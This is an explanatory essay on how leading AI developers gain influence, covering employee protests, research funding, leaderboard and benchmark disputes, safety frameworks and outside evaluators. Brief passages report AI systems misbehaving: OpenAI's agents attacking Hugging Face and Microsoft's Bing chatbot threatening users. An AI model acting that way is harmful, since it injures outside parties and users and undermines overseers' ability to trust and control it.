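Employees had a clearer success with a smaller demand. In 2025 Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes candidates it considers hostile to AI development. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which summarises a *WIRED* article, reports that they promised another $25 million for 2026. Some OpenAI employees were already uncomfortable with the Brockmans' political donations that February, and staff questioned Lehane about the group at a meeting in May.

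On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a statement the company was about to publish, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an article based on internal messages. In it, OpenAI said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company. By the end of September, Greg Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to make the second donation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that he said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI.

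This is the best evidence from 2026 that employees changed a decision, because Brockman's explanation refers to trouble inside the company. Outside pressure may also have contributed, since campaigners had urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over his separate $25 million donation to a group supporting President Trump. The concession was easy to make because OpenAI lost no product or revenue, Brockman kept his money, and Leading the Future had started with more than $100 million in commitments, so it could continue without him.

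Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting them. OpenAI had recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, which is the mechanism Hirschman described.

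OpenAI's spokesperson, however, told Curi that employees debate policy but that the company's positions ultimately depend on how quickly its technology is advancing. People close to the companies also told her that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired three people to work on state policy as efforts to regulate AI grew in both parties. A company that expected to lose a fight against regulation would make such hires whether or not its researchers objected, so the case for researchers' influence is weaker here than for the donation.

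Google's employees had won a similar concession eight years earlier. In early 2018, employees learned from an internal mailing list that Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, in a programme called Project Maven. *Gizmodo* made the work public that March. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. According to *Gizmodo*, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

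The signatories made up about 5 per cent of the workforce, far below the 90 per cent at OpenAI in 2023. They could still win because the contract was worth little to Google. The company told employees it was worth $9 million, while Google's parent company had revenue of about $137 billion that year. Internal emails suggested that the work could grow to $250 million a year, which would still have been less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The protest also threatened Google's ability to recruit AI researchers, whom it needed for much more valuable products.

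In February 2025, Google withdrew the concession by removing the promise about weapons from its principles. It had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024, it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. That contract, shared with Amazon, was worth about $1.2 billion, and the protesters had occupied offices instead of only signing a letter. Both differences from the earlier protest made Google less likely to give in, so its changed response doesn't prove that employees in general had lost influence.

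### Who can afford to object?

On 1 October 2026, the day after the *New York Times* reported that Brockman had dropped his donation, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. They were the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had written publicly about the dangers of AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had written that he disliked much of what OpenAI did but was very happy to be allowed to say so.

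Korbak later said OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, the outside organisation it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was part of his work. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI models open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that they also feared the dismissals would discourage other employees from speaking freely.

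OpenAI denied this on 9 October, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and alleged a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, but it did not explain what the breach was. Without that information, neither outsiders nor most OpenAI employees can settle the dispute. Confidentiality therefore makes it harder for staff to act together, because colleagues who might have defended the three researchers could not tell whether the dismissals were justified.

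Shares can also keep employees quiet. In May 2024, *Vox* reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from these agreements. Even without such an agreement, employees who own shares have a reason to avoid doing anything that would lower the share price. Once they can sell their shares, they may be rich enough to resign without another job. Anthropic's share offering could therefore make its staff more cautious until they can sell and more independent afterwards.

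Famous researchers can take more risks than other employees. Curi reports that their contracts often give them shares on favourable terms, and that companies give them wide freedom to criticise the industry online. Workers who are easy to replace have much less protection. *WIRED* reported in September 2025 that, during a dispute over pay and working conditions, the contractor GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who rated answers from Google's AI. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced in September 2026, aims to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. If it succeeds, employees would depend less on a few famous researchers to speak for them.

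Researchers also disagree about what to demand. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of the worried insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. A chief executive who hears both demands can satisfy the first group and lose only some of the second. Other critics make no specific demand. When Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" but didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *Researchers Leave OpenAI, Anthropic With Dire Warnings* (2026). Google's employees had named a contract, but even a sympathetic employer would not have known what to change in response to Sharma's warning.

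Critics also disagree about whether to stay. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters when its shares began trading. Hubinger shared many of his fears but had not followed him out in September. Hirschman described the risk of staying with an example from the American government during the Vietnam War. Officials who doubted the war stayed in their posts, hoping to do some good, and their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters. Their colleagues could predict what they would say, so it was easy to let them speak and then ignore them.

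## How do leading developers shape what counts as good research?

Frontier developers also influence researchers who have never worked for them. They publish papers that others cite, release tools and models that others build on, support the benchmarks people use to measure progress, and pay for research at universities. If reviewers come to expect large experiments and record scores, a graduate student with four GPUs will struggle to publish, however original her idea is. That standard would favour the richest developers by rewarding the capital they already hold, as Bourdieu expected.

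### Papers and building blocks

In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) used 66,175 AI publications from 2010 to mid-2023 to compare companies. Google and Microsoft had the most publications and citations, while OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind had the most citations per publication. Cottier and his colleagues also cite a finding by Joel Klinger and others that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as other papers.

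This citation advantage is weak evidence of influence. Companies hire researchers whose work is already cited, and they can afford more impressive experiments. Readers may also cite a paper because it comes from Google, which would be an example of Merton's Matthew effect. Comparing a researcher's papers from before and after she joined a company would control for differences between researchers, but not for differences in equipment.

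Cottier and colleagues looked at which methods developers adopted. This is more direct evidence of influence than citations, which may be only a courtesy, because adopting a method changes what an engineer builds. They listed the innovations in a survey of large language models, traced each to its earliest paper, and checked which of them the ten largest publicly documented models used. Google's innovations, including the transformer, appeared most often, and OpenAI's appeared about a third as often. But Google trained some of the largest models itself, such as PaLM, so part of its score probably comes from using its own ideas.

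A released model can have a similar effect, as Google's BERT did at universities. Researchers there didn't need to be persuaded that BERT was important, because it was free, it worked well, and they could study it without paying to train their own model.

Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2024), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, estimate that 19 organisations, a mix of companies and universities, account for about a third of citations at the main computational linguistics conferences over ten years. They describe their paper as an opinion piece. Their figure is rough because they looked up where authors work now, so a paper written at a university may count toward a company its author joined later.

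### Does company research narrow the field?

In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that the variety of topics in AI papers had stopped growing. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range than academic ones and concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute. Companies may have drawn the field toward methods that suited them. But researchers everywhere also had good reason to take up deep learning after AlexNet, so the field might have narrowed without pressure from companies.

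Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, compared academic, company and mixed teams using about 9,250 studies with both a paper and public code, drawn from computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems. Houssard measured the variety of topics by Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of papers on each topic. For example, with four topics and a base-2 logarithm, an even spread gives an entropy of 2, while 85 per cent of papers on one topic and 5 per cent on each of the others gives 0.85. Houssard repeatedly drew samples of equal size so that the larger group would not look more varied just because of its size.

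Academic papers covered more topics and combined them in more unusual ways. Mixed teams chose topics much as company teams did.

| Team | Share of studies | Formally published after the preprint | Citations after two years | Stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 79.5% | 23.2% | More than company teams | Fewest |
| Mixed | 15.5% | 14.3% | Most | More than academic teams |
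| Company only | 5.1% | 4.7% | Fewest | More than academic teams |

The publication rates seem low for every group, perhaps because the records missed some conference papers, but the rate for mixed teams again falls between those for companies and purely academic teams. Mixed teams and companies also released more elaborate code than purely academic teams, whose code was often a simple supplement to the paper.

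Houssard concludes that academics who work with companies give up some of their norms in return for resources and attention. The results fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the academics who found company partners had already preferred company topics. Teams that mix academics and company researchers may also do better because they have more compute, better-known members or larger audiences. Following researchers as they moved between kinds of team could have helped separate these explanations, but Houssard did not do this.

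Purely academic teams produced four fifths of the studies in Houssard's sample, and they still explored more topics and published more often. These results are clearer evidence against the idea that companies have taken over academic research altogether. But the sample leaves out secret work, so it underrepresents the research that frontier developers value most.

### What papers praise and who pays

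In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues annotated 100 influential papers from 2008 to 2019 to identify what they presented as valuable. Only 15 per cent of the papers connected their project to a social need, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that values related to performance were far more common in these papers than user rights or ethical principles.

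The preference for high scores on shared tests is older than today's frontier developers. The American defence agency DARPA was already funding contests on such tests in the 1980s. But the preference suits rich companies, because spending more money raises scores more reliably than it produces new theories.

Meeting the standard has also become more expensive. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis counted the experimental results in the tables of the 50 most cited computational linguistics papers of each year. The number rose markedly over the decade, and most recent papers contained between 100 and 300 results. Every extra comparison takes compute, so a reviewer's request for a few more experiments is much harder for a small university to meet than for Google.

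A study by Ren and others, cited by Casper and colleagues, found that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. A developer could therefore improve its safety scores by scaling up to a more capable model, without learning anything new about safety.

Companies also pay for university research and sponsor conferences. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, first released in 2020, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science faculty at four leading universities. Most of the faculty whose funding could be traced had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. The Abdallas compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research.

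The comparison is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. A professor who once spent a summer at Microsoft counts as connected to the industry even if she now criticises it. Companies may also choose professors who already work on topics the companies like. Stronger evidence would come from comparing academics who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the winners' topics then moved closer to the company's interests than the others' did, the money would be the likely cause.

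### How private testing can lift a rank

Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, lets developers test unreleased models under invented names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They identified 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 and 10 from Google over three months, but none from academic laboratories. The site published only the score of the version that a developer released.

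Choosing the best of many scores can raise a model's rank even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,400, while a rival submits one copy of a model whose true rating is 1,410. Each score is based on a sample of votes, so it contains random error. If these errors are normally distributed, the best of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true rating.

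| Standard error of each score | Average best score of the ten copies | Chance that one copy beats the rival | Chance that the best of ten beats the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1,415 | 24% | 68% |
| 5 points, after four times as many votes | 1,408 | 8% | 34% |

So the weaker model will probably win in the first case, even though the developer has not improved it. More votes reduce the advantage but don't remove it as long as the developer chooses which score to publish using the same votes that produced it.

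Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, where many of them worked. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores didn't show a difference in quality. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer can gain from this kind of error by publishing the higher score and hiding the lower one.

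LMArena's operators had a better argument about how much private testing raises scores. Singh and her colleagues had simulated such testing, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The gain depends on how much the versions differ, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, roughly what one would expect from a standard error of 5 points.

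LMArena also argued that the advantage disappears as people cast new votes after the release, and that a good test should help developers find their best version. If the versions really differ, some of the gain is a real improvement. But 11 points could matter on launch day, when journalists report the ranking. In March 2026, 9 points separated Anthropic in first place from Google in third.

Access to Arena's data may matter more than chance. Developers can see what people ask in contests involving their models, so those whose models appear in more contests see more questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 per cent of contests, compared with a high of 3.3 per cent for Reka, a small startup.

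To test how much such data helps, Singh and her colleagues trained models on different mixtures. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human votes. The experiment shows that developers can train for Arena's style of question, but not how many places they would gain on the real site.

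Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Cohere competes with the companies whose privileges its researchers criticised, and LMArena needs those companies to submit their models. LMArena said that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Even if the rule applies to everyone, a company that can afford to train 27 versions will benefit from it more than a university that can afford to train one.

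Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest real example of a distorted rank, though luck didn't cause the distortion. The version tuned for conversation ranked second, while the version the public could download ranked around 32nd. The programmer Simon Willison later criticised the organisers' first reply to Singh and her colleagues for not addressing developers' ability to choose the best of dozens of private scores.

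The criticism had some effect. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* describes an April 2026 policy under which a privately tested model's score remains preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. This should remove most of what developers gain from scores that are high by chance. But developers can still test several versions and receive conversation data from those tests, so they keep their advantage in data.

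### Who owns the test?

A developer can also pay for a benchmark. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, up from around 2 per cent for earlier models. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for the work, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

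Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions. OpenAI could see the questions and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI was holding back. OpenAI denied that the material had guided o3's development, and it had received the questions only shortly before the announcement. But a developer with access could benefit without training on the answers, for example by choosing whichever of two model versions did better on the test.

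The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure but said his organisation could not vouch for it before running its own test with the withheld questions. The released o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI had used more compute, so the result doesn't prove that OpenAI had cheated. But the secrecy about funding made an honest result harder to believe. Epoch AI promised to be more open with contributors in future.

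In July 2026 OpenAI disputed how the non-profit ARC Prize tests models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. A program called a harness shows the model each position and carries out its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. OpenAI's own harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. In one game, Sol solved all six levels with this harness, whereas no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

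When OpenAI released Astra in September, ARC Prize published two scores for it (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With the standard harness, which lets any model keep notes of its choice, Astra scored 62.7 per cent at a cost of about $26,000. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9 per cent for about $19,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and gave the higher score.

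The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than how much the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness even with its reasoning setting off. The article also corrects a widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which TNW had repeated in its own launch coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness.

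Both of Astra's scores are useful. A customer who can switch on OpenAI's features may care more about the higher one, while someone comparing developers needs scores measured under the same conditions for all of them. OpenAI's complaint may have encouraged ARC Prize to publish a second score, though the order of events doesn't prove it. ARC Prize ran the tests itself and published both results with their conditions, so it kept some control that Epoch AI had lacked in December 2024. OpenAI could promote the score it preferred, but the other one stayed public.

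### From open papers to secrecy

Merton described the sharing of results as a norm of science, and AI companies once mostly followed it. OpenAI promised at its founding in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish, and Google published the transformer in 2017. Before 2020, according to Casper and colleagues, outsiders could generally obtain the code, models and methods behind the best AI systems.

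OpenAI moved away from open publication in stages. In 2019 it delayed the full release of GPT-2 for nine months, citing possible misuse. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a long paper but sold access to the model instead of publishing it. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, design and training data, citing both competition and safety. Google later became more restrictive too. The *Washington Post* reported that Jeff Dean told Google's researchers in early 2023 to share their work only after the company had used it in products. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

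Safety can justify keeping some methods secret, but it doesn't explain everything developers leave unpublished. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the chatbot but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on what had gone wrong. Other developers could have learned from such a report, and it probably wouldn't have helped criminals, but it would have embarrassed Microsoft.

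*Middle-Status Conformity* (2001), by the sociologists Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman, offers a reason why some companies could break the old norm more easily than others. It argues that firms of middling rank conform the most. The most respected firms can depart from custom because nobody doubts that they belong, while the least respected have little to lose. On this view, OpenAI and Google could stop explaining their methods because researchers already took them seriously. Safe Superintelligence is an even stronger case, since investors, who knew Sutskever from work he had published elsewhere, backed it although it had no product and disclosed little about its research.

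Millions of people had also used ChatGPT by March 2023, so they could judge OpenAI's models without a paper explaining how the company had built them. Because OpenAI had both high status and a popular product, it is unclear from this case which of the two allowed it to keep its methods secret. University researchers usually have neither a product nor a famous employer to protect them. They need publications to get jobs and grants, which keeps them in the older credibility cycle.

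A developer that keeps its methods secret can still read what others publish. Each company gains most by hiding its own methods while its rivals and universities share theirs, so each has a reason to stop publishing, even if all of them would learn faster under the old norm of open publication.

### Openness as a rival claim to standing

A challenger can use the old norm of open publication against companies that have abandoned it. In May 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote during an argument with Elon Musk that research counts as science only if scientists publish it in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Meta was then releasing its Llama models with open weights. By LeCun's standard, it deserved more respect than OpenAI whether or not it had the better model. Meta could also afford to give models away because it earned its money from advertising.

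DeepSeek had even more to gain from openness because few people outside China knew it. Researchers had little reason to trust its claims about R1, as they might have trusted a famous company's, but they could download the model and test it. DeepSeek also described its training methods, and other teams soon tried to reproduce them.

OpenAI's response is the best sign that this strategy influenced an incumbent. Days after R1's success, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In August 2025 the company released two open-weight models, its first open language models since GPT-2, but kept its best models closed. DeepSeek and the other challengers had made openness more respectable, though developers could still lead the field without it.

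Open weights also give outsiders less than LeCun's definition requires. Outsiders can run and change the model, but they can't reproduce it without the training data. The developer may not earn much from the recognition either. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot AI's open model, but SpaceX bought Cursor, not Moonshot.

A company may give up openness when its position changes. Meta, for example, kept the training details of Muse Spark secret. This suggests that Meta's openness depended on whether it was useful to the company, though it doesn't mean that LeCun was insincere about open science.

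People outside the leading companies are trying to revive the norm of open research. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes a meeting in San Francisco where AI researchers and executives worried that a few closed laboratories were collecting too much of the field's talent, compute and data. The meeting's organiser, Andy Konwinski of the Laude Institute, told them that only decisions by people like them would close the frontier. Researchers can indeed choose where to work and what to publish, but those who decline a frontier developer's offer give up the compute they would need to test their ideas on the largest models.

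## How does standing become influence over safety rules and government policy?

A well-regarded developer can influence safety rules without formal authority. Other companies may copy its practices, and officials may ask for its advice and follow some of it.

### Why organisations grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another. A government or a large customer may press organisations to adopt a practice. Managers who don't know what works may imitate an organisation that seems more successful or legitimate. And people with the same training and professional contacts bring the same ideas to different employers. A practice can spread in any of these ways without making the organisations that adopt it more effective.

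Nobody yet knows how to prove that a powerful model is safe, so this theory predicts a lot of imitation among AI developers. Imitation is also the most direct way for status to become influence, since uncertain managers copy the companies they admire. But pressure and shared professional norms can make companies alike too, and timing helps to distinguish the three causes. Companies under pressure tend to act just before a deadline, while imitators act after a leader does. Professional norms often appear among advisers and researchers before any company adopts them.

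### How safety frameworks spread

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what safeguards it then needs. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the safety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards.

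| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise governments that they will publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish frameworks or drafts around the time of the Paris summit |
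| January 2026 | A California law, SB 53, begins to require large developers to publish a framework |

The British government's November 2023 summit may have hurried both Anthropic and OpenAI into publishing their safety frameworks. The government had asked leading developers to describe their safety policies before the summit, and OpenAI said that October that it was already working on its framework. OpenAI's framework came out three months after Anthropic's and had the same basic design, with a list of dangerous abilities, thresholds for each, and safeguards tied to those thresholds, so OpenAI may also have imitated Anthropic.

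Anthropic was also passing on an idea from ARC Evals, a small non-profit now called METR. Anthropic thanked the group for helping to develop its policy, and a week later the group published a general description of such policies. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's third reason, because the norm existed among specialists before a prominent company adopted it.

Government pressure best explains why later companies adopted frameworks. Four companies published theirs within days of a deadline that governments had set, and California then required by law what companies had promised to do. Anthropic's example therefore probably influenced what the frameworks looked like more than how many companies wrote one.

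Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes Anthropic's example influences other companies mainly through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when Anthropic leads.

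The mechanism is plausible, given how much developers will pay for a few researchers, but Amodei names no practice or company that it changed. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Anthropic's rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

### Does a retreat spread too?

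In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that under the revised policy, the company would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model merely because it didn't yet know how to make the model safe. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead.

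OpenAI had loosened its framework ten months earlier, in April 2025, giving itself the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic acted later, but the commitment it removed was the strictest public example. Both companies still paused some work after weakening their promises. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI suspended some training and withheld a model, and Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model.

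Companies may copy each other less when they weaken safety commitments than when they adopt them. A company needs some outside reason to make a burdensome commitment, but it can see for itself what it would gain by weakening one.

Companies can also formally keep a practice that no longer constrains them. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures to look legitimate and keep them separate from daily work. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, accuses Anthropic of something similar. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin says the company wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains no binding rules about models it uses only internally. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing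 to sell to companies based in China. Both men could be right, because a company may make real sacrifices while limiting what the law can hold it to.

### A proposal among rivals

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan for the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

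1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, roughly like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, since competition law makes some agreements risky.
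3. Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability. Amodei wrote in 2026 that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Admitting evaluators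 was the easiest part to match, because OpenAI could do it without knowing what its rivals would do, and refusing would have looked bad so soon after the Hugging Face attack.

Zuckerberg publicly rejected calls for an industry slowdown. He argued that each company already has good reason to slow down when safety requires it, because customers avoid agents that disobey them and companies are liable for harm (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta had delayed its own Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait. He supported outside evaluators and urged other developers to follow Meta in using most of their compute for products instead of self-improving AI.

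His argument is strongest for harms that customers notice. It is weaker for a rare disaster that would mostly hurt people who never bought the product and could cost more than any company can pay. Meta also had an interest in the outcome. It was catching up, and a slowdown might have left it behind and protected Anthropic's lead.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta's models had reached the frontier by October, and argues that a coordinated effort fails if one party refuses to comply. Such agreements are fragile even without an open refusal. If five developers each had an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping to a slowdown, all five would keep to it only about a third of the time. Evaluators don't need every developer to take part, because METR can learn something useful at Anthropic whatever Meta does.

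### What the companies have carried out

Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted outside evaluators, on different terms. The table's information on Anthropic comes from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Its information on OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, comes from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

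| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Kept back | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
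| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents and practices; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

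METR's place at Anthropic is close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, as conclude both thezvi and Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. METR will also work at OpenAI, where it will examine the largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro. OpenAI acknowledged that this assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, but at four months it is much longer than the six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

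Anthropic has not given every evaluator the same terms as METR. SecureBio, which reviews the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's risk report, needs approval to publish. Reuters reports that both companies earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR had published its own conditions the day before Anthropic announced the arrangement. A developer that has made a public pledge needs a respected evaluator to make the pledge believable, which gives the evaluator some bargaining power, although the developer still chooses which evaluators to admit.

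The second step has gone less far. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing their most advanced models, saying they meant to moderate the pace of their work, not stop it. On 30 November both companies published proposals for common rules. Amodei asked for laws on risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The company complained that it had paused training in September without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

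OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If a model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The measure is precise, but it depends on the test text and on how a developer divides text into tokens, so rivals would first have to agree on both. Training by trial and error can also make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, which is one reason to use other tests alongside it, as OpenAI suggests.

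Each company proposed a rule that it had already begun to follow. Anthropic had embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had just published its perplexity figures. Bourdieu would expect this of leading members of a field, though a company that wants a rule for honest reasons would also follow it before proposing it.

### Access, drafting and outcome

A developer has access when officials meet with it, and it takes part in drafting when its wording goes into the rule. It has influenced the outcome only if the final rule differs from what officials would otherwise have adopted. Access is the easiest of the three to prove, but it reveals the least about influence.

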